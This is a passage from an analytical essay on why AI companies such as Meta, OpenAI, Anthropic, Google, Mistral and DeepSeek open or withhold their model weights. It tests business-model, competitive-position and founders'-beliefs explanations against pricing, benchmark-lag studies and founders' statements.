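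In July Meta opened its Model API to American developers through a waiting list. *Meta Sparks A Price War* calls this the company's first paid access to its models. Meta charged $4.25 per million output tokens, while Anthropic and OpenAI charged between $25 and $50 for their leading models. Zuckerberg said that other developers' margins were very high. The article points out that Meta, like Google, can cover its AI costs from advertising, whereas some rivals depend on fees and subscriptions. A low price therefore hurts those rivals more than it hurts Meta, and releasing weights for free would have the same effect.

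Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, added a second, much lower price. Customers who let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers pay $0.20 per million output tokens, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. Meta is giving up about 95% of the fee in exchange for data. This suggests that even an advertiser loses valuable data by releasing its weights, because people who run them on their own computers send Meta nothing. The razor-and-blades argument leaves out this loss.

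On 10 August, Zuckerberg made the case for releasing open models again in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that AI becomes dangerous when a few companies or governments control it, and that spreading it widely lets people and institutions check one another. In his view, the worst outcome would be leading developers training powerful models and keeping them to themselves. He also wanted the United States to lead in open models, and said Meta would resume releasing "some" now that its new AI division was running. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

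Zuckerberg's essay has a commercial side, although he does not present it that way. Meta will offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through an auction, so the model would create demand for the computing. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for advertisers, noted that the essay runs to more than 6,500 words without mentioning advertising, Facebook or Instagram, although advertising had brought Meta $59.36 billion in a quarter. The omission doesn't show that a commercial motive was decisive, but it is a reason to test the essay's principles against what Meta kept for itself.

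Other possible motives concerned Meta's standing more than any product. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Openness would also set Meta apart from them and give it a political argument for public support.

### Whether Meta's revenue plans changed first

If the business model explanation is right, Meta should have decided to earn money from its models before it closed them. The public dates do not settle whether it did. Zuckerberg warned about open releases almost a year before Meta first charged for access, and Meta launched the closed Muse Spark three months before charging. But Meta began showing an interface to business partners on the day it launched Muse Spark, so it was presumably already planning to sell access. How much earlier it made that plan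 is unknown.

Meta did have a growing reason to want revenue from its models. Meta (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 its revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion, while its costs rose 68% to $51.6 billion. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after costs, fell from 40% to 20%. Not all of the extra spending was on AI, and these figures come from after Meta changed course. But they show why Meta, which could once treat its models as a minor expense, might now want them to pay for themselves.

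These dates rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which companies funded by advertising release their models openly and companies that sell access keep theirs closed. Advertising paid for both Llama in 2023 and Muse Spark in 2026, so it cannot by itself have caused the change in posture between them. The dates are consistent with the version in the worked example, in which the advertiser closes its models once it expects enough profit from selling access. But outsiders cannot see what a company expects, so supporters can make the explanation fit any date if they may assume that expectations changed whenever the posture did.

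Meta's October release is firmer evidence for the business model explanation. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company promised in August to open it, Nolan reports. By the end of September, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg described in the quarterly results as the company's first frontier model. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 until mid-October, and the stronger Wonder models remained available only through its own services, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

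Meta sold Muse Spark 1.2 while it was its best model and released its weights once it had a better one to sell. Zuckerberg had written in August that even a two-month lead over rivals is "incredibly valuable", and at least two months passed between the model going on sale and the release of its weights. Meta may have needed the time for extra safety training, and the order of events may have been accidental. But a company that wanted the goodwill of an open release while losing as few sales as possible would choose the same order.

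### Selling services around free weights

Mistral has no advertising business or large cloud company behind it, so it has to make its money from AI. It sells access to its models, an assistant for companies, and help with adapting models and installing them on a customer's own computers. Published weights make those services easier to sell. A bank or a ministry can test the model before signing a contract, and can keep running it if Mistral raises its prices or goes out of business.

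Until 2025, Mistral fit the rule that developers guard what they sell. It gave away smaller models and charged businesses for the larger ones. It kept Medium 3 closed but offered to install it on paying customers' machines, which shows that a closed model need not stay on its developer's servers. Mistral withheld permission for everyone else to use the model without paying.

The rule fits less well from December 2025, when Mistral began giving away its largest models as well. A supporter of the business model explanation can point out that Mistral's income was already shifting towards a complement, since in June 2025 it had announced Mistral Compute, a service offering customers computing power from its own data centre. That order of events fits the explanation. But by December anyone could download strong Chinese models for free, so Mistral may have had little choice about giving its own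 away. The Large 4 release also differs from Meta's in that the free version was better than the preview that came before it.

The idea that companies guard what they sell fits DeepSeek and Moonshot less well, because both charge for hosted access to the same leading models whose weights they publish. The usual reply is that these models are now so large that most customers would rather pay someone else to run them, and that the developer is well placed to do so. This works only if the developer can run its model more cheaply or reliably than other hosts can, because otherwise publishing the weights just creates competitors.

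Alibaba fits the complements argument better. It charges customers to run its open Qwen models on Alibaba Cloud, and Xu and colleagues use it as their reference case. They cite a count by the model-sharing site Hugging Face showing that other people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen models by August 2026. Running any of these models requires computing power, which Alibaba sells. Alibaba earns nothing when users choose another company's cloud, but open release may also bring it customers who would not otherwise have tried Qwen.

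### Who gains without building the best models

Many companies that favour open weights can profit from them without building a leading model. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) listed seven firms that offered access to it, including Groq, Fireworks AI and Together AI. Customers could also get the weights through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All of these firms can charge for computing on a model they did not pay to train. Google's cloud division offers Meta's open model even though the company keeps its own best models closed.

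Chip makers gain in much the same way. Meta tuned the open model to run on a pair of Apple's desktop computers and published software that speeds the model up on Nvidia and AMD chips. A few giant developers buy the chips that run closed models, and several of them design their own. Open weights spread demand across thousands of smaller customers, who have to buy or rent the chips on the market. Nvidia also releases its own open-weight models, the Nemotron family.

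Open models give companies that build applications bargaining power. A developer of closed models can raise its prices or start competing with its customers, but their option to switch to an open model limits how far it can go. According to Xu and colleagues, the signatories of the July 2026 open letter included model developers, cloud firms, hardware companies and application companies, and they argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. Both points may well be true, but they are also what one would expect from companies that sell the complements or buy the models.

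In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) calls this pattern strategic market openness. He treats a release as a form of outsourcing, in which the developer leaves outside firms to do part of the work of turning a model into products and competes for influence over those firms. He also reports that critics accuse companies of "open washing", meaning that they claim the reputation of open source while meeting only some of its conditions, and strengthen their own position by doing so.

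These interests explain why companies support open weights better than they explain why developers release them. A hosting firm that signs a letter supporting open weights still cannot make Anthropic publish Claude's. It can influence releases only by owning a model, as Amazon and Nvidia do, or by funding another company's.

### Whether the business model follows from the posture

A developer's decision to release or withhold its weights may shape its business model, rather than the reverse. A company that has released its weights will struggle to charge much for access, so it looks for other income, while one that has kept them can sell access. Closed developers would then rely on access fees because they are closed.

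OpenAI's early history supports this reading, because it withheld a model before it depended on selling one. It held back the full GPT-2 in February 2019, when it was a non-profit with no product to protect. It set up a profit-making arm the next month and first sold access to a model in June 2020. However, it may have had paid products in mind all along, and it did eventually release the full GPT-2.

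The reverse causation objection is much weaker for companies with an older business. Meta sold advertisements and Alibaba ran online shops long before either trained a large language model, so neither business can be a result of the company's AI posture. Among the nine developers, reverse causation is mainly a problem for the start-ups, whose products and policies developed together.

The older companies pose another problem for the business model explanation. Google, like Meta, earns most of its money from advertising, but it has never released the weights of a Gemini model. Supporters of the explanation reply that Google also sells cloud services, and that a chatbot which answers questions directly can replace the searches next to which Google places its advertisements. A good free model may therefore be a substitute for Google's main product, while it is a complement to Meta's. This reply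 is reasonable, but it means that predicting a company's posture requires knowing both its main source of income and how a free model would affect that income. People can easily disagree about that effect after the fact.

### What it predicts about security

If companies protect what they sell, their security should depend on how they make money. A developer that sells access to its model should protect the weights about as strongly as the sales it would lose from a theft justify. It has good reason to keep out criminals who would resell the model and competitors who would run it. It has less reason to spend enormous sums on stopping a foreign intelligence agency that would use the weights in secret and take no customers. By this logic, a developer working towards the highest of RAND's five security levels needs some motive beyond its own sales, unless it fears that a foreign state would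 give the model to a rival company.

The few available figures are consistent with this explanation but are weak evidence for it. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models, disclosed more about weight security than Meta, which was then giving away its best-known models. But they also disclosed more than Google, which sells access too. A better test would be whether Meta tightened its protections when it kept Muse Spark closed, but Meta has published too little to tell.

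The business model explanation also predicts that companies that publish weights will still keep their methods and data secret. None of the open releases that Mozilla checked fully described their training data, which fits this prediction. A full description would help competitors and do little to sell a complement, but fear of lawsuits over copyrighted material would also lead a company to withhold it.

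Companies that sell access to their models have reason to oppose distillation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale copying of this kind, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta, however, had been selling access for about a month and should have started to worry about its own models when Zuckerberg defended distillation in August 2026. Meta had distilled Muse Glimmer from its own larger model, Muse Spark, but copying one's own model is not in dispute. Meta may have judged that it could learn more from stronger models than others could learn from its own. If so, its position depended on how far it trailed the leaders and could change if it caught up.

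## The competitive position explanation

Meta's defence of distillation may have depended on how far it trailed its rivals. The competitive position explanation applies the same idea to every decision about openness, holding that a company's position relative to its rivals matters more than what it sells. On this view, a company with the best model keeps it closed because customers will pay for something they cannot get elsewhere. A company that trails has little to sell and may gain more by giving its model away, since a free model attracts users, draws in outside help and limits what rivals can charge.

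*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports a common argument for this view, that developers became secretive at about the time their models became economically useful. But the business model explanation fits that timing equally well. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing companies in the same kind of business whose models are ahead of competitors' by different amounts.

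### Eighty-six models

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, made that comparison. He took 86 models from a Stanford database and used their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing earns 25 points out of 100. He then estimated

y = α + β(Q − Q*) + γX + ε

where y is 1 if the developer released the model openly and 0 if it did not. Q is the model's score, and Q* is the score of the best open model available at the time. X stands for the developer's characteristics and the model's own score, and ε for everything the equation leaves out. The coefficient β shows how the chance of release changes with each point of lead over the best open model.

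In all four versions of the equation, β was −0.010 or −0.011, so a model 10 points further ahead was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Profit-making companies were 18 percentage points less likely than other developers to release a model openly, but Google, Meta and Microsoft, the three that Habibi classed as Big Tech, were 21 points more likely to do so than other companies. In the simpler version without a Big Tech effect, the gap for profit-making companies was 14 points.

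A 20-point lead almost exactly cancels the Big Tech effect. The table compares the predicted chance of release with that of a non-profit whose model has no lead.

| Developer | Lead over best open model | Effect of developer type | Effect of lead | Total, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0 | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| Big Tech | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Big Tech | 20 | +3 | −20 | −17 |
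| Start-up | 20 | −18 | −20 | −38 |

A Big Tech company with no lead is about as likely as a non-profit to release its model. With a 20-point lead, it is about as likely to do so as a start-up with no lead. The 20-point figure is rough. The margin of error on the Big Tech effect runs from about 3 to 39 points, so the lead that offsets it could be anywhere in that range.

The model's own score made no difference once the equation included its lead. This result doesn't rule out either competition or danger as a reason companies close their models. Danger should grow with ability, so the result seems to count against the danger explanation. But a company worried about danger might also consider how much its release would add to what anyone can already download, which depends on the lead.

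These data are out of date. Habibi gives no end date for his sample of models, but he collected his other data in early 2024, and the paper appeared in the month DeepSeek released R1. His chart of ten leading developers includes no Chinese company. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored about 86 on the MMLU exam, some 23 points above Meta's largest LLaMA model, but good open models now score around 90, so a 20-point lead over them is no longer possible. The equation also has no term for release date. Early models were mostly research projects that developers routinely published, so part of the effect may reflect changing habits rather than changing leads.

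### Why a small lead favours release

Habibi also built a theory of the choice. A company owns a language model and a share of the applications that could use it. In each period it can release the model for good or keep it closed a little longer. If it releases the model, everyone who uses it helps to improve it:

next quality = q + ψK(own) + φK(others)

Here q is the model's current quality, and K is the computing power that the company or outsiders devote to using it. ψ and φ measure how effectively that computing power improves the model. If the company keeps the model closed, it loses the last term but can charge other firms for access. Firms that decline to pay use and improve the best open model instead.

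The fee a company can charge for access to its model depends on its lead. When the lead is small, access earns little and outside help is worth more, so the company releases the model. Above some threshold, the fees are worth more than the help, and the company keeps the model closed. A closed company should also charge less than it could, because each customer it drives away helps to improve the free rival. A company gains by investing in the open community if its lead is below a threshold, and by weakening that community, for example by lobbying for restrictions, if its lead is above it.

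Companies of intermediate size are the most willing to release their models. A company with few applications of its own gets little from a better model except access fees, so it stays closed. A very large one can improve the model without outsiders. Habibi uses patent data to argue that even the technology giants count as intermediate, because most uses of language models lie outside any one company's business. He warns against taking the numbers in his simulations literally.

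Some evidence suggests that outsiders do contribute. Habibi compared the activity of about 6,400 language model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of 4,800 programmers who worked on unrelated software. After Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the programmers', depending on the method. The researchers' activity had already been rising, and Habibi doesn't claim to have proved that LLaMA caused the increase. The result also doesn't show how much of the extra work was useful to Meta.

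### How open, and for what return

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) examines why some companies that release model weights release more than others. The sample covers 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. Jamison and Yu gave each model 0, 0.5 or 1 for its weights, licence, training data, design, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running, and averaged the six marks into an openness index. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B scored 0.92, and Mistral's Large model of November 2024 scored 0.42.

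They then counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model each month, and estimated

ln(s ÷ s₀) = 11.1q + 6.45O − 14.9(q × O) + other terms

where s is the model's share of developers and s₀ the share who chose none of the models. O is the openness index and q is the model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other terms cover price, past adoption, the company and the month. Collecting the parts that contain O gives the effect of more openness on adoption, 6.453 − 14.923q, which falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43.

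If a company replaces a research-only licence with one that permits most commercial use, one of the six marks rises by half a point. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters then rises by about 39% for a model of median quality (0.17) but falls by about 16% for the best model in the sample (0.575). Jamison and Yu suggest that a freer licence is less useful to most developers when a model is strong, because strong models are too big for them to run and adapt themselves, though they haven't tested this.

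By their estimate, these immediate gains cover less than half of what openness costs the company. The rest of the return comes later, because developers who build on a model produce data, bug reports and techniques that its owner can use in the next one. A hundred more developers were associated with a next model about 0.05 better on the same quality scale. The table shows the estimated short-run value to each company of one more adopter, in arbitrary units. There is no figure for OpenAI.

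| Company | Short-run value of an adopter | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.89 |
| DeepSeek | 0.38 | −0.19 to 1.70 |
| Meta | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.22 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.13 |

Only Alibaba shows a clear short-term return, which makes sense for a company that sells cloud computing. The others seem to be giving up money now in the hope of a better model later, as a company trying to catch up might. Openness also declined as models in the sample approached the frontier.

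This supports the competitive position explanation less than it appears to. Every model in the sample has public weights and gets full marks on that item, so the study cannot show why a company would withhold them. Jamison and Yu looked for an extra loss from openness near the frontier, and their estimate was close to zero. They think the term for quality times openness had already captured it. If so, the data cannot show whether a company has more to lose or its model is harder for outsiders to use.

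The index blurs the same distinction, because big models lose marks for being hard to fine-tune and run. DeepSeek's R1 scored only 0.42, partly for that reason. It also got half marks for its licence, a standard open one that earns full marks under the index's own rules.

The split between short-run and long-run returns depends on a normalisation, a value fixed before the rest of the calculation. To estimate the cost of openness, Jamison and Yu assumed that an adopter was worth 2.5 units in the short run. Their next step put the value at 0.03, about eighty times lower, and the procedure was unstable when they repeated the steps to make the two values agree. Starting from 1 instead of 2.5 changed the long-run coefficient from 1,724 to 0.05, and starting from 5 changed it to 3,449. The ratio between the long-run and short-run coefficients hardly changed, so Jamison and Yu are probably right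 that the choice mostly affects the scale. But they calculate the long-run return by multiplying the short-run response by the quality of the company's next model and some constants. The two are so alike that the data provide little evidence about how much each one matters.

### How far open models trail

Neither study covers the leads companies have now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

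The research organisation Epoch AI got a similar answer in May from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag rose to six months when the open model's score had to be strictly higher. An earlier calculation, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave a lag of three months.

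Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In finance, the lag may have disappeared for some tasks. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

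The general figures probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train more for the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It added that outside hosts may run open models badly, which would make their private test scores too low.

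Even so, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the gap between closed and open models as narrow and finds no visible tendency for closed models to extend their lead. It also cites evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money. A company selling access to the best model therefore has a lead worth protecting, but perhaps only three to six months before a free model catches up on most tasks.

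Open models would trail by just as much if the leaders withheld their weights purely out of principle or fear, so the lag alone is not evidence that leading makes companies withhold them. A better test is to follow one company as its lead changes.

### OpenAI and gpt-oss

OpenAI provides the strongest evidence for this explanation. It had kept the weights of its language models private since GPT-2 and was still selling access to them in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open model within months. OpenAI's lead had shrunk before this announcement, while its business model had stayed the same.

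OpenAI had ample money and users when it announced an open model. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the announcement coincided with a $40 billion funding round and that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The industry insiders Goldman interviewed gave several reasons for the change. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks thought that value was moving from models to the systems built around them. A bank that will not let its data leave its own computers, or a factory whose machines have no internet connection, cannot use ChatGPT, and OpenAI had nothing else to offer them. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, argued that an open model would let OpenAI serve such customers, so that they would not have to turn to another company's model.

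Rao did not think the release was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek, but he said OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill if it ignored developers who preferred open models. Meta had most of the influence among those developers in the West, and Altman criticised it by promising not to copy the Llama licence's limit on very large companies. OpenAI's head of global affairs also gave a political reason, saying that American open models would spread democratic AI.

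Rao also predicted that the open model would be big, but not too big, because OpenAI could not undercut its paid products. *OpenAI's Strategic Shift*, a United Nations University article, reports that OpenAI withheld the training code and details of the data when it released gpt-oss that August, and that the models generally did worse than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. The article suggests that OpenAI chose these limits deliberately, but offers no direct evidence.

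On Epoch AI's index, the releases closely followed a company's lead over the best free alternative. The larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8, below the 145.8 of Alibaba's best open model, which had been available to download since July. GPT-5, which OpenAI released as a closed model two days after gpt-oss, scored 150.0. The margins of error for gpt-oss and Alibaba's model overlap, but there is no sign that OpenAI gave up a lead.

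When OpenAI released gpt-oss, the company's o3 was level with xAI's Grok 4 at the top of the index, and GPT-5 put OpenAI in front two days later. The rule that leading companies close their models and trailing companies open them therefore doesn't fit OpenAI. It does fit both releases when applied to individual models, since OpenAI opened gpt-oss, which gave it no lead, and kept GPT-5 closed. Xu and colleagues likewise expect the return on openness to depend on competitive position. The reported clampdown on staff access that summer is also consistent with this explanation. OpenAI could share a model that gave it no lead and still guard the methods that might restore one, especially since there were signs that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's o1.

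### Google's two families

Google has made the same distinction for longer, keeping its Gemini models closed while releasing the smaller Gemma models openly. Epoch AI gives the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, released in June 2024, a score of 119.5, slightly below the 121.2 it gives Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, an open model released two months earlier. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 with open weights while continuing to sell access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models available.

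Google has kept Gemini closed while its position among the leaders has changed. In June 2025 its best model was about half a point behind OpenAI's o3. In November Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 153.5, against 150.0 for GPT-5, and about three weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it. If a company's rank decided its posture, these changes should have had some effect on Google's. Google's lead over the best open model, the measure Habibi used, also changed. It shrank to less than a point in late July 2025, when Alibaba released a stronger Qwen3, and grew to about 8 points in November. Neither measure explains why Google's policy stayed the same, unless the company thought a few months of near-parity were too short to matter.

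Competitive position doesn't easily explain Google's policy on research papers either. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. The six-month delay that the Financial Times reported in April 2025 applied to generative AI papers that Google DeepMind considered strategic. Current and former staff said the lab was especially reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use.

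That fits a company competing for first place, but Google tightened its rules while it was trying to regain ground lost to ChatGPT, not while it was comfortably ahead. The explanation still holds if a company that trails slightly also has methods worth hiding, but then it predicts secrecy about methods for every serious contender and doesn't explain any differences between them. The timing is also unclear, because the report describes rules that Google had introduced gradually.

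### Followers that stay closed

Not every trailing company releases its model openly, but some apparent exceptions still fit the competitive position explanation. When xAI launched Grok 4 as a closed model in July 2025, it was level with o3 on Epoch AI's index. Meta's Muse Spark trailed the best closed model by 2.6 points in April 2026, but it was about 7 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models at the time. Meta therefore had a lead over open models to protect, as OpenAI did.

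Other exceptions are real. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, although it scored 144.9, slightly below the open model Alibaba had released in July. In April 2026 it previewed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2, on the same day that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, also scored about a point below the best open model. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, and a general index may miss strengths that customers pay for, such as coding. But none of these models had a measurable lead to explain why its developer kept it closed.

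The usual reply is that small companies need the revenue from their models. One participant interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that start-ups are unlikely to open their models because they sell access to them and "the model itself is all they have", whereas big companies have other services to sell. In Habibi's theory, too, a company with few applications of its own depends on access fees.

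This reply brings back the business model, so competitive position no longer explains posture independently of what a company sells. It also implies the opposite of what some of the nine developers do. Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are much smaller than Alibaba, yet they release their best models openly, while Alibaba keeps its largest one closed.

The explanation is better at predicting which models a company will release, if it releases some and sells others, than whether the company will release any at all. It does little to explain why Anthropic kept its weights private both when it trailed and when it led.

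Habibi's theory also implies that Moonshot should be increasingly tempted to stop releasing its weights. Its model is 93 days behind the closed frontier and 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo, so Moonshot has more to sell than most open developers ever had. It still released the model's weights in November 2026.

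## The founders' beliefs explanation

According to the founders' beliefs explanation, companies such as Moonshot and Anthropic decide whether to release weights based on convictions their founders held before they had anything to sell. This would account for why Moonshot gives away weights it could charge for, and why Anthropic has kept its weights private whether or not it had a lead to protect. A founder who fears that a free model could help someone make a biological weapon will not release weights, whatever the company's market share. A founder who believes that research advances through publication, or that the greater danger is a few firms controlling AI, will release them. Each then hires people who agree, and the policy lasts because the company's staff and reputation have formed around it.

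Founders' beliefs would explain why companies that seem similar behave differently. Anthropic and DeepSeek are both young, have founders with research ambitions, and sell access to their models, but only DeepSeek publishes the weights of its best models.

### How an early choice can last

In 1965 the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that the period in which a type of organisation first appeared determines part of its present structure (reprinted in *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, 2010). The building trade, for example, took shape before large offices existed, and it still relied on independent craftsmen long after factories employed many clerks. Stinchcombe thought an old form might survive because it was still the most efficient, because tradition and vested interests protected it, or because the organisation faced too little competition to need to change.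 Later scholars named the effect imprinting, after the way newly hatched geese follow the first moving thing they see.

Stinchcombe wrote about whole industries, and Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999), in *Building the iron cage*, made a similar argument about individual companies, using young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They found that conditions at a firm's founding continued to affect how many managers it employed. For an AI developer, the process would start when its founders state a belief and write it into a charter. Researchers who want to publish would then apply to companies that let them, while those who worry about misuse would apply elsewhere. After a few years, a change of policy would drive away people the company cannot easily replace.

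Imprinting has two weaknesses as an explanation of AI developers' policies. If a founding policy lasts because it still benefits the company, the founders' beliefs explain why it was adopted but not why it has lasted. AI developers also face intense competition, and Stinchcombe expected old organizational forms to survive best where competition was weak.

Founders can also claim any belief they like. Their words are evidence only to the extent that someone without the belief would have been less likely to say them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a founder is equally likely to be sincere about safety or to care only about revenue. If a sincere founder would give a speech about safety 95% of the time and a revenue-minded one 80% of the time, the speech raises the chance of sincerity from 50% to only 54%. If a sincere founder would turn down a profitable contract on safety grounds 60%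 of the time and a revenue-minded one 10% of the time, turning it down raises the chance from 50% to 86%. Choices that involve a real sacrifice therefore deserve more weight than speeches.

### What OpenAI's founders meant by "open"

OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The same month, Musk, a co-founder, justified this openness on safety grounds, telling the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate the rest.

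The founders' private view was narrower. Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that it was fine not to share the science, though sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its mission, so it had an interest in which emails it released.

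The OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles from April 2018, made much the same point more politely. OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. Ten months later, it withheld the full GPT-2 model. This evidence suggests that OpenAI's founders had planned its retreat from openness.

The charter fits the beliefs explanation, but perhaps too easily, because in it OpenAI said it would publish less at some point without fixing when or how much. That is compatible with staged release, paid access and the omissions in the GPT-4 report, but it would also have been compatible with staying open for another five years. Altman's account to the Senate in May 2023, reported in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), is vaguer still. He said OpenAI was founded on a belief in the promise of "safe and beneficial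 AI", which Meta or DeepSeek could equally claim.

OpenAI's view of regulation has changed more than its charter has. The Information reported in 2023 that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted governments to regulate the most capable models so that bad actors could not easily use them, which could have hampered Meta and start-ups that relied on open models. By 2026 OpenAI had signed a letter opposing premature restrictions on open weights. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but OpenAI's emphasis had changed under the same chief executive.

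### Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before he left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he said the group was convinced that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that making them bigger would not make them safe. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

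Neither conviction is about releasing weights. OpenAI had already stopped releasing them with GPT-3, so the founders did not move from an open-weights company to a closed one. Their departure explains why Anthropic would be cautious, perhaps more cautious than OpenAI, but not why it keeps its weights closed.

Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it generally does not publish work on making models more capable because it does not want to speed up progress. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei told senators that Anthropic aimed to lead by example in publishing techniques that make AI safer. Together, these statements describe a policy of publishing safety methods while generally withholding methods that make models more capable. A company could also adopt this policy to build a good reputation and limit competition.

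*Core Views* also reports a choice that probably did hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became a household name, while Claude reached the public the following March. Anthropic could not have known in spring 2022 how large the market would be, and an early launch might have failed. But a company that cared only about revenue would have had little reason to wait.

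At the same Senate hearing, on 25 July 2023, Amodei said that open source was good for most sciences, that small and medium models were not seriously dangerous, and that even the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). But he thought it would be very dangerous if open models kept growing. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and found that current tools could fill in some of the missing steps, though unreliably. He thought models might fill in all of them within two to three years. He added that a developer can no longer cut off a user after an uncontrolled release.

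He added that releases by companies spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars should not get the goodwill people extend to small open-source projects. That description fit Meta, which had released Llama 2 a week earlier and was becoming a competitor.

Such beliefs can also help explain security spending. The business model explanation doesn't easily explain why a company would pay to keep out a foreign intelligence agency that would never take its customers. Amodei told the senators that he worried about a state, criminal or rogue group stealing a model that had cost millions to train. In July 2026 he called authoritarian governments overtaking the United States in AI his primary concern. Someone who believes that has a reason to spend far more on protecting model weights than the risk of lost sales would justify.

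### Open research as a conviction

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, set up Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013 and has said that he took the job on condition that the laboratory publish its work. He favors openness for two reasons. He thinks current AI is nowhere near threatening humanity, so releasing it carries little risk. He also expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. In a February 2024 interview with TIME, he argued that people with many different languages, cultures and values could not depend on a few closed systems for that information.

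Meta's reversal is hard to attribute to LeCun's departure, as an imprinting explanation would. LeCun announced that he was leaving in November 2025, five months before Meta launched the closed Muse Spark, but Zuckerberg had already warned in July that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. LeCun's views help explain why Meta had a laboratory full of people who expected to publish. But he never ran the company, and his views could not keep its weights open once Zuckerberg, who was chief executive throughout and controlled the shareholder vote, changed his mind.

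Mistral is a test of imprinting in a younger company. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on the first LLaMA at Meta. Mistral's first model was open, but the company began selling a closed one within a year of its founding.

DeepSeek supports the explanation better. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that a closed model gives only temporary protection against a disruptive technology because others will catch up, and that DeepSeek's real advantage was a team that kept learning. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that open source was more a matter of culture than of commerce. Asked whether DeepSeek would later close its models, as OpenAI and Mistral had done, he said it would not.

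Liang said this six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so he was making a prediction that could have failed. The company has since kept releasing weights as its models gained commercial value. But his reasons overlap with self-interest, since pride and respect attract engineers whom DeepSeek would otherwise have to pay more. Sutskever had also argued in 2016 that openness helps recruitment, though he and Liang disagreed about whether the benefit would last.

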